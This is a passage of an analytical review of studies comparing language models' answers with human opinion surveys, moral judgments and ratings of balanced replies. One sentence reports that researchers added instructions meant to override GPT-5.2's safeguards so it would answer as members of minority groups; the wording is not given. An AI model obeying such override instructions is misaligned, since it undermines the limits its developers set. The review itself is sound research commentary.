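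The accuracy of GPT-4's answers for women fell from about 50 percent when the prompt said only "female" to about 35 percent when the answers came from detailed personas. This could not happen in a real survey, because splitting women by religion and recombining the groups gives exactly the same women. A more detailed description does not necessarily bring the answers closer to what a group thinks, because the model may respond to "Roman Catholic" with the Church's position instead of the views of Catholics.

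### Comparisons between countries

An answer near the centre of American opinion may be far from the centre elsewhere, so the choice of population matters as much as the choice of measure. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models as recent as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with people in 66 countries and territories, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model to give a percentage for every option, at first without naming a country, and scored the results with OpinionQA's formula.

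GPT-5 had the best average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 against the United States and 0.89 against Chile, but 0.79 against both Egypt and Myanmar. It scored only 0.82 against China, although a Chinese company developed it. Shuffling the answer options barely affected which countries the models matched best, so a preference for certain letters does not explain the pattern here.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1's answers leaned toward a few countries and away from the world average. They suggest that the model had captured an "average" view across countries, because its scores were very similar for the countries it matched best. But they also averaged the human distributions and scored the result against each country. This average matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did, while DeepSeek-R1 did better for some rich countries and about equally well for the United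 States. The model's percentages are also hard to interpret, because a model that is not told which population to describe may be estimating opinion in the United States, in the world or in no particular population.

The language of the questions made a modest difference. When Liu and colleagues asked the questions in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's score against China rose from 0.82 to 0.85. GPT-5's score against Germany stayed at 0.88 when they asked in German, but rose to 0.91 when they told it, in English, to answer as a German.

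Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's moral judgments in several languages with the World Values Survey and a similar European survey. The judgments varied by language, but this variation did not preserve the real differences between countries. The judgments were closest to public opinion in Western, educated, rich democracies. A user in Cairo who takes a chatbot's balanced reply for the local consensus is therefore more likely to be wrong than a user in Chicago who does the same, even if both write in their own language.

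### Tests by a polling company

Some of the most recent tests come from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in showing that simulated surveys fail. However, its reports include enough figures for readers to check some of the reasoning, and one of the results favors the models.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compares a survey of 1,500 American adults with a simulation in which OpenAI models answered as each of them. For the whole population, the best model, GPT-4o mini, was off by about 4 percentage points per answer option. It put approval of Donald Trump at 39 percent, compared with 42 percent among the real respondents. For groups defined by race or age, the average error was 8 points. The model had 85 percent of Black Americans disapproving of Trump, when the real figure was 70 percent. It also put about a fifth of individuals on the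 wrong side, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the total.

The same model did badly on a question about limiting local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes, a proposal too recent to be in its training data.

| | Limit the rules | Keep the rules | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 41% | 0% |

The model's result is wrong even without the people who didn't know, because those with an opinion favoured keeping the rules by 61 to 39 percent. The simulation produced a majority for the less popular side and no undecided respondents. Morris found that the newer models o3 and GPT-5 had larger errors than GPT-4o mini.

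Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, 2,000 people and 52 single-answer questions sent in by other researchers. The average error per option was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care, where party and age are weak predictors of, for example, whether someone has ever received poor treatment. The questions were different from those behind the earlier 4-point result, and many were harder to predict, so the higher error doesn't show that models had become worse.

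Morris and Leff also report that GPT-5.2 regressed toward the mean. When one option was 10 points more popular than another among real people, it was on average only 8.2 points more popular in the simulation, a slope of 0.82. They take this as a sign that the model gives more uniform answers when it is uncertain. But Galton's effect does apply here. If the simulated shares were exactly as extreme as the real ones but had a correlation of 0.82 with them, the slope would also be 0.82. Errors averaged 14.5 points, so the correlation must be well below 1, and we can't conclude from the slope that GPT-5.2 pulls opinion toward the middle.

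### Training on survey data

Defenders of simulation can reply that most of these tests used models without preparing them for the task. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) describes the evidence as inconclusive. Some researchers have used personas, worked examples or fine-tuning to approximate the opinions of groups, while others have seen the same methods fail, particularly for minorities and people outside the West.

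The best case for fine-tuning comes from Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*. They built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 answer distributions, each showing how one group answered one question. They trained four base models to match the distribution of answers from the group named in the prompt. Unlike ordinary post-training, this rewards a model for reproducing disagreement.

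The test used OpinionQA questions that were not in the training data. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the real answers of 22 groups, so a lower number means a closer match.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best persona prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

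Giving every option an equal share would produce a distance of 0.178. With personas alone, the two Llama-2 models hardly improved on that, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would predict. Fine-tuning reduced the distances in the table by 32 to 40 percent (Suh and colleagues give the range as 32 to 46 percent). A fresh sample of real respondents would still be far closer, at 0.031.

The improvement carried over to questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. On these questions, the distance for Llama-3-70B fell from 0.160 to 0.096. The improvement also carried over to age groups, which were not in the training data. For these groups, fine-tuning closed about 45 percent of the gap between Llama-2-7B and a fresh human sample, nearly as much as for the groups it had trained on. Before fine-tuning, the level of education named in the prompt had no sensible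 effect on this model's answers. Afterwards, its answers for each level were closest to those of people with the same or similar education.

This is good evidence that language models can represent a divided public. It also weakens the claim that their errors are random, since a model couldn't learn to correct random errors on questions it had never seen. But the remaining error is about three times the human limit. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much survey data would reduce Mistral-7B's error to 0.07, still more than twice that limit.

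A cheaper method is to calibrate the model's answers without changing the model. This involves surveying real people on some of the questions and using the differences between their answers and the model's to adjust its answers to the others. It works only if the model's errors are similar on both sets of questions. A correction based on Trump's approval rating, which the simulation put 3 points too low, would not have helped with the question on zoning.

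### From survey options to default replies

Fine-tuned simulators differ from the models that people chat with. SubPOP shows what a base model can learn about groups when researchers train it to match the share of each group that chose each answer, whereas developers train assistants for other goals. The persona tests also differ from ordinary use, because Morris and Leff had to add instructions meant to override GPT-5.2's safeguards before it would answer as members of minority groups.

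Questions without a persona come closer, but the multiple-choice format still rules out a balanced answer. The model has to answer with a letter, and researchers often count only the probabilities of the letters. In OpinionQA, the post-trained models refused to answer as little as 1 or 2 percent of the time, although developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also cite work showing that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it writes freely. A survey score for text-davinci-003 or GPT-5 therefore can't show whether the model's balanced prose represents anyone's opinion.

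*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that a model's default choice can track public opinion. GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, lifespan and working conditions, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The paper reports that GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

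A model can get this result, which sounds better than human accuracy, just by choosing the most common answer, because that answer matches more people than a randomly chosen person's answer does. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can often identify which life most people would choose. But a majority of 55 percent would produce the same result, so it can't show that the majority amounts to a consensus.

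## How well models match people when people agree and when they split

A model that tracks opinion should vary its answers more as people agree less. If 95 percent of people would give the same answer, the model should nearly always give it too, and if people split evenly, its answers should as well. An average over many questions can hide whether a model does this, so several recent studies group their questions by how much people agree.

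Their results should be interpreted carefully, because even very crude models can produce striking patterns. The table shows the total variation distance between people's answers to a yes-or-no question and the answers of two such models. One model always gives the majority's answer, and the other answers yes and no equally often.

| People who give the majority's answer | Entropy (bits) | Always the majority's answer | Yes and no equally often |
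|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 85% | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The first model appears to match people very well where they agree and poorly where they split, and the second does the reverse. Neither model's answers become more or less firm as the level of agreement among people changes.

### SimBench

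Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to gambles and moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models on them. They scored each model as

100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal shares' distance from people),

where the second distance is an average over the dataset. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that always gives every option an equal share scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had the best score, 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0.

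Hu and colleagues then compared 13 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the assistant made from it. They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, the entropy of people's answers divided by the maximum for that number of options. Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions) raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost in a straight line as entropy rose, disappeared at about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. The invented survey on taxing the wealthy has a normalised entropy of 0.92, so it would fall in the range where tuning lowered the score.

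Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to the way post-training favours a single best answer. Their statistical breakdown of the average effect gives this some support. Tuning narrowed the assistants' answers, which lowered their scores by 1.7 points, while its other effects, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.5.

The base models' advantage on divided questions is decent evidence that assistants understate disagreement, but weak evidence that base models' answers track it. In the table above, the two crude models tie at an entropy of 0.81, almost exactly where Hu and colleagues found the crossing. The match may be partly luck, since many of their questions had more than two options. But some base models scored barely above 0 (Llama 3.1 70B got 1.2), and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already found that base models tend to spread their answers evenly whatever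 the question.

Hu and colleagues also tested the two kinds of model differently. They read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked the assistants to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. When they read several assistants' answers from letter probabilities instead, the scores dropped sharply, in many cases far below 0. The assistants' published scores therefore measure how well they can estimate a group's answers, not how well their own choices match those answers.

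Hu and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduces Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Minitaur is a smaller version with 8 billion parameters.

| Llama 3.1 | Base model | Assistant | Tuned on human choices |
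|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 | 14.5 (Minitaur) |
| 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 | 8.5 (Centaur) |

The assistants did best where people agreed, while Centaur and Minitaur did better where people disagreed more. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers could combine the two kinds of training. That is plausible, but the ranking reverses between the two model sizes, and a model that simply spread its answers evenly would also show Centaur's pattern.

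Training on laboratory choices may not teach a model much about opinions. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 new experiments, only three of the fourteen beat the best model without this training. The survey training by Suh and colleagues, which carried over to a different institution's questions, seems a better way to represent a divided public.

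### Moral verdicts

People probably ask for moral advice most often when the answer isn't obvious. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe something they did and strangers judge it. Since models train on Reddit, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword the posts and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. Models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

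When at least 90 percent of people agreed, the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was close to people's. In the most divided cases, the two shares differed by an average of about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a panel that mixed answers from ten models. If people split evenly, a difference of 34 points means that a model gives one verdict 84 percent of the time. That verdict was usually "acceptable", so a model will probably reassure a user who has done something divisive.

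*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier test based on the Moral Machine, a worldwide study of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Larger models shared people's overall preferences but followed them almost without exception, while people were more evenly divided.

The models in the Reddit study also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 kinds. Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and only 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. Thousands of people will naturally have more varied concerns than ten models, but that doesn't explain why the models relied so heavily on autonomy.

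Russo and colleagues then drew a few values for each answer, in proportion to how often people cite them on that topic, and told the model to judge by those. The average difference between the model's verdicts and people's fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most divided cases. The values came from the same comments as the verdicts, so the method still needs a test on other people. But the result suggests that a model can produce a realistic split if it starts from different values each time.

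In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues had people and eight models choose which of two patients should get a kidney. In 14 pairs that differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, people chose the less popular patient 17.3 percent of the time, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 percent for the models.

They also used pairs from earlier research on cases that persistently divide people. When one patient had the stronger claim on every consideration, over 90 percent of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. In several of the contested pairs, most models chose the patient whom most people did not choose. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time on the waiting list. A model that only exaggerated the majority's view would never favour the minority's choice, so these models must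 also weigh the considerations differently.

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin to decide which of two patients should get a kidney, people used it across most of the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still far less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

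Fine-tuning helped somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on the same people's other decisions. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58 to 77 percent correct, or from 45 to 66 percent when flipping a coin was an option. The fine-tuned models now flipped coins too, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 percent of people's flips.

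Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate. That may be too harsh, because the models had no information about whose decision they were predicting. If 20 percent of people flip a coin on every pair, a model that flips at the same rate will still miss 80 percent of their flips. A fairer test would compare the model's share of flips on each pair with people's share.

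### Everyday advice

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,262 personal problems, each with two possible actions, such as confronting a colleague who spreads lies or letting it go. For each problem, ten people chose the action they thought was better, and 25 models each gave advice 20 times in their own words. The prompt required the models to commit to one action, so the study shows what users get if they insist on an answer. It can't show whether balanced replies are more common where people disagree.

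When the ten people split five to five, a model still gave the same recommendation in more than 91 percent of its replies, on average. Different models also tended to agree with each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different families, and on average at least 83 percent of the replies agreed, however divided people were. If the models had chosen by tossing fair coins, average agreement would have been about 62 percent, because the larger side of ten tosses averages 6.2.

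*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five frontier models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios. They disagreed on the other 21, most of which philosophers also dispute, such as whether to torture someone to find a ticking bomb.

Models also miss some cases where people agree. When eight of the ten people in the advice study chose the same action, even the strongest models recommended the other one in roughly 15 to 20 percent of scenarios. The small sample could explain some of these misses. If 60 percent of the public prefers an action, there is a 12 percent chance that exactly eight of ten random people will choose it, making the scenario look like a strong consensus. But some misses are hard to explain this way. In one scenario, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland would end in five minutes. All ten people advised checking work schedule and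 savings first, even if that meant missing the deal, while Grok 4 recommended booking the trip.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also reach the same verdict as the majority without sharing the majority's reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short cases from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions. Three people and seven models judged each case, and for three of the five kinds of case they also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of cases.

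People's and models' reasons differed most in cases about duties and excuses. In one, a driver claims not to have to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across all such cases, people most often marked the excuse as irrelevant (37.9 percent), while the three leading models most often marked it as morally wrong (57 percent). This difference could lead to different verdicts if the driver of the stolen car said instead that the toll booth was closed. Someone who looks only at the excuse would accept it, but a model that reacts to the theft might not.

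People also differ from one another in their reasons. On a scale from 0 (no reasons in common) to 1 (all in common), two people's reasons for calling an everyday act wrong overlapped by 0.42 on average. The overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. So a person shares only slightly less of their reasoning with a model than with another person, and the similarity between the leading models is more striking. The five human judges had similar Central European backgrounds, and a more varied group would probably have agreed less.

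### Simulated discussions

Some researchers use groups of model agents to simulate how people reach agreement. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 online discussions of a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is any card showing a vowel or an odd number. Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it that person's pre-discussion answer, and let the agents talk. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in either chat or reasoning mode.

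In this study, a group reaches consensus only if all its final answers are identical, which is a stricter standard than a large majority. The human consensus rate depends heavily on whether it includes the participants who never posted a message, about a fifth of the total.

| Answers that count | Groups | Human groups in consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded choice, even if the member never posted | 100 | 24.0% |
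| Choices of members who posted | 100 | 57.0% |
| Answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Every member's choice, only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

Under the first rule, one silent member with a different choice prevents a consensus. Agents almost never stay silent, so comparing them with the 24 percent would exaggerate the difference. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, the agents reached consensus 85.2 percent of the time in chat mode and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode. These rates are 34 and 44 percentage points higher than people's. Using submitted answers gives almost the same gaps. Shao chose these two comparisons only after seeing the results, but the comparison planned in advance, which uses the first rule, gives even larger gaps.

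Finding the right answer does not explain why the agents agreed more. When Shao disguised a famous puzzle by replacing its letters and numbers with neutral words, 98.7 percent of the groups in reasoning mode reached consensus, and 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In chat mode, much of the agreement came from the agents' conversation. On the original puzzle, hiding the agents' messages from one another cut consensus from 87 to 31 percent.

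Results from logic puzzles may not apply to discussions of opinion. In an extra test with five classroom groups, who discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents held on to their starting opinions more than the students did and converged less. Five groups are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason not to apply the puzzle result to a debate about taxes.

### May an adviser simply decide?

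Most of these studies compare one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people, and it's fair to ask why the two should match. A surgeon whose colleagues are evenly split over an operation recommends what she thinks is best rather than choosing at random. A model that copied the public's split would give opposite advice at random to users with the same problem, which wouldn't help any of them.

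Taubenfeld and colleagues accept much of this. They use the comparison to find where models' advice is uniform, and don't argue that an assistant should pick its advice at random from people's opinions. They are concerned about scale. If a million people each ask a friend about a dilemma on which opinion is evenly divided, about half of them will get each answer. If they all ask a model that gives the same answer 91 percent of the time, about 910,000 will get that answer. Dickerson and colleagues likewise defend the comparison by arguing that a single deployed system answers the same kind of question many times.

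The number of people a model advises is a good reason to worry about it giving them all the same advice, but it doesn't make random advice any better. So the objection is right that an adviser may decide what to recommend. That doesn't justify treating the advice as a consensus, though, because an adviser who is free to decide isn't reporting what other people think. The surgeon's patient won't know how the surgeon's colleagues are split unless the surgeon mentions it.

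A model's firm tone doesn't show how settled its verdict is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that when a model's verdicts varied across repeated judgments of the same case, small changes to the case were more likely to flip them. Someone who reads a single reply can't see that variation.

An assistant could also recommend one action and add that about half of people would choose the other. Russo and colleagues similarly suggest giving users who ask only once a single reply that combines several moral perspectives. Any percentages in such a reply would be rough. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimates in SimBench were an average distance of 0.19 from people's real answers, which is enough to turn an even split into 69 to 31.

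## Ratings of model answers by people on opposing sides

A balanced answer may be acceptable to nearly everyone even if it matches no one's opinion. Researchers can test this by asking people on both sides to rate the answer.

Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate model answers to questions about 20 divisive issues. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to heavily charged in either direction. One question was why so many people are against taxing the wealthy. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each gave a default answer to every question. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more replies to each question, one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and one balanced. The balanced replies had a short opening, two paragraphs of equal length, one for each side, and a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs. In total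 there were 1,600 replies of about 150 words each.

Each participant took a side on four of the issues and read one reply on each, without knowing where it came from. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". Stray and colleagues scored the ratings from 0 ("strongly disagree") through 0.5 ("neither") to 1 ("strongly agree").

### Maximum equal approval

A graph can show each reply as a dot, with conservatives' approval on the horizontal axis and liberals' approval on the vertical axis. Economists call the outer edge of these dots a Pareto frontier. A reply is on the frontier if no other reply is rated higher by one side and at least as high by the other. The frontier runs from the upper left, where liberals approve most, to the lower right, where conservatives approve most.

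Next, draw a diagonal line through all the points where the two sides approve equally. The reply with maximum equal approval is the one where the edge crosses the diagonal. With only a handful of real replies there may be no dot exactly there, so Stray and colleagues choose the reply on the edge with the smallest value of

|conservative side's score − liberal side's score|.

The table gives the average scores over all 20 issues. The last column uses the reply that opposing sides approved of most equally, chosen separately for each issue.

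| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was the most equally approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
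| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Grok's default reply shows why the first step is necessary. Its two scores differ by only 0.01, as do the balanced reply's, but both sides liked the balanced reply better.

Each side rated the balanced reply only 0.06 lower than a reply written entirely from that side's point of view. Replacing GPT's default reply with the balanced one would raise ratings by 0.08 among conservatives and lower them by 0.03 among liberals. So even judged by approval, these defaults, apart from Grok's, were not quite in the middle, and asking GPT for balance brought its reply closer to it.

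Readers were mostly not split over the balanced replies, which scored 0.68 on average. The average alone can't show this, because it would be the same if 68 percent of readers strongly approved and 32 percent strongly disapproved. But taking each reader's ratings of all seven statements together, 42 percent of readers gave the replies 0.75 or more, only 4 percent gave them 0.25 or less, and over half were in between. "Broad approval" in this study therefore means that few readers objected to the replies, rather than that most were enthusiastic about them.

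The winner on each issue is less certain than the averages. Each kind of reply got about 186 ratings per issue, or 93 from each side if the sides were equal in size. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides has a standard error of about 0.04, which is enough to change the winner on issues where several kinds of reply are close.

People also rated the statement "This AI response is fair". On average, they agreed with it almost as much for the balanced reply as for a reply that argued only their own side, with a difference of 2 percent or less. A reader who calls a reply fair may mean only that it is fair to them. This is a good reason to collect ratings from both sides, as Stray and colleagues did, and to distrust a developer or user who has asked only one side.

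These ratings can't show how much people agree on the issue, because the definition gives the two sides equal weight however many people are on each. A reply about a tax that 90 percent of people support has to please the other 10 percent just as much. Stray and colleagues defend this as a way to protect minorities, who often have less power, and to keep people on all sides using a shared source of information. Neither argument for such replies shows that they reflect public opinion.

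### Where balance works less well

Every issue had at least one reply that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but some issues were much harder than others. On hate speech and school vouchers, the best replies reached 0.70 with both sides. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced reply than for one that took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower in the same comparison. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers disliking that the other side appeared at all.

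Which side the default answers favored also depended on the issue. On school vouchers and hate speech, conservatives liked most of them more than liberals did. Grok's replies were almost perfectly balanced on average partly because liberals liked them more on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

Answers to emotionally or politically charged questions earned lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially when they were the model's default answers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer of the views found in real online discussions when the user's belief is known. A loaded question can reveal that belief, so someone who asks why anybody would oppose taxing the rich may get a less balanced reply than someone who asks whether to tax them.

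Some readers object to balanced answers as false balance, meaning that the text treats two positions as equals when the evidence or the moral stakes favour one of them. The participant who denied that school vouchers have two sides made this complaint, even though people on both sides rated the best replies on that issue unusually highly.

Few readers complained of false balance. Stray and colleagues had a model sort the comments of people who strongly disliked a reply, and it found this complaint in 10 percent of comments about balanced replies and 6 percent of those about default replies. Few people strongly disliked a balanced reply, so the 10 percent amounts to only about 15 readers out of some 3,700. A more common complaint, in 45 percent of the comments about balanced replies, was that the reply was one-sided, even though its two main paragraphs were the same length. Media researchers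 have often found that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

But the number of people who complain of false balance doesn't show whether they are right. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. On a question of fact, an answer that gives each side an equal paragraph could please both sides and still mislead everybody. Stray and colleagues hope that readers will object to misleading arguments and so push replies toward the truth, but they leave this to future research. I expect readers to object more to the other side's errors than to their own side's, since people seldom object to false claims they believe.

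Equal space can also mislead readers, who may well assume that the public is evenly split too. Somebody also has to decide which positions get a paragraph. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding by group size, so that a reply with room for five positions represents any like-minded group that makes up at least a fifth of the population. They didn't test this rule, and each issue in their study had exactly two sides, with no option for people in between.

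There was good reason to divide people issue by issue. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers on their four issues, and views on labour unions and the death penalty had little relation to the general left-right scale. A reply acceptable to both Democrats and Republicans may therefore still be unacceptable to people who disagree about unions. The mixed answers don't settle the dispute over political moderates, because seven in eight people would give a mix if they answered four questions by tossing a coin.

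The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were younger than Americans in general, and most were women. It is unknown whether balanced replies do as well in other countries.

### When raters see only similar replies

When developers collect comparisons for a reward model, people can appear to agree because of which replies they were shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers two secular replies, both groups can only choose the better-written one. Their choices will match, and a reward model trained on those choices will not reflect their different preferences.

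Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared three replies to each, two reflecting opposite values and one balanced. Participants picked their favourite from these three and a default reply from Llama 3.3.

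Most of the prompts concerned two scales that researchers developed from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put personal freedom first. On the first scale, a person who always picked the secular reply scored 1, and a person who always picked the traditional reply scored 0. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models write their own answers to the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the same scales.

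In every country, people's scores centred on the balanced point but spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers were nearly all on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41 percent of people had scores in the range the models covered, and this overstates the overlap because it includes anyone who was more secular and self-expressive than every model. On these prompts, the models' answers therefore matched neither the spread of people's preferences nor their average.

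People's scores probably differ somewhat more than their tastes do. Each person saw 20 prompts, or about seven per scale, while each model's score was averaged over the full set. Someone choosing at random among three replies worth 0, 0.5 and 1 would have a standard error of about 0.15 after seven choices, so even people with identical tastes would get different scores. A balanced score can also come from choices that cancel out, as with centrist scores in politics. But neither problem can explain why the models' scores fell to one side of the people's scores.

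Raising the temperature didn't reliably make the values in replies more varied, since more random wording doesn't mean more varied values. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four replies from the same model included a traditional reply, and 30 percent included one with survival values. Independent draws would produce this pattern. If a model writes a traditional reply 4 percent of the time, the chance of at least one in a set of four is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15 percent.

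Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a model to write all four replies at once and to make them represent diverse values. Each reply can then depend on the earlier ones, as happened when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival reply rose to 53 percent.

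Zhang and colleagues also tested what models could learn from the choices. Four common methods did poorly at steering a model toward traditional or survival values when the candidates were ordinary replies, even when those replies came from 21 different models. All four did much better with sets that a single model had written by the new method. Zhang and colleagues used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. It gives raters a chance to disagree, although it still depends on which values the model treats as diverse, and nearly half of the sets had no survival reply.

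Pooling models also helped little in a study of creative writing. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured how many human responses closely matched at least one of a model's. On tasks such as thinking of uses for a rope and writing Harry Potter stories, a second group of people closely matched about 89 percent of the first group's responses, while five small open models averaged 35 to 47 percent. The models missed unusual responses most often, and each added model contributed less than the one before. This is some of the better evidence that models write near the centre of what people write, though the study did not test opinions.

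### Whether readers find their own view

A reader can approve of a reply that hardly mentions what they think. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 1,208 Americans to rate from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented their own perspective. The title refers to the "Overton window", the range of views a society treats as reasonable. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 political questions and 45 on topics such as religion, family and honesty.

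Participants also wrote their own views and voted on other people's statements. Poole-Dayan and colleagues grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if that group rates the reply at least 4 on average, and the reply's score is the share of viewpoints it covers. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42 after adjustment for question difficulty. The best replies from all eight combined covered only 69 percent of viewpoints. When viewpoints were weighted by group size, the models averaged 0.48, less than the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to score above 0.52, by a small margin.

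On gun control, participants fell into six groups. The largest, about 61 percent of participants, wanted stricter laws. OpenAI's o4-mini covered that group and a small one with a mixed position, so it scored 0.33 (two of six groups), or 0.66 when groups were weighted by size. The other seven models covered none of the groups.

That seems to sharply contradict the approval study, where every issue, including gun control, had a reply that both sides rated above 0.60. But much of the apparent conflict may come from the cutoff. An average of 4 on a five-point scale equals 0.75 on Stray and colleagues' scale, so a reply rated like their balanced one, at 0.68 and 0.69, would cover neither side. With a cutoff of 3.6, the lowest that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried, it would cover both. They report that the ranking of the models was fairly stable across cutoffs, but we can't infer from a stable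 ranking how many viewpoints a reply covers.

The groups are also very small. About 60 people answered each question, and on police funding they fell into 17 groups, some with a single member. On a question about Russia, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints, but only 7 percent of participants, or about four people, held those four. The score that weights groups by size is therefore the safer guide to how many readers feel represented.

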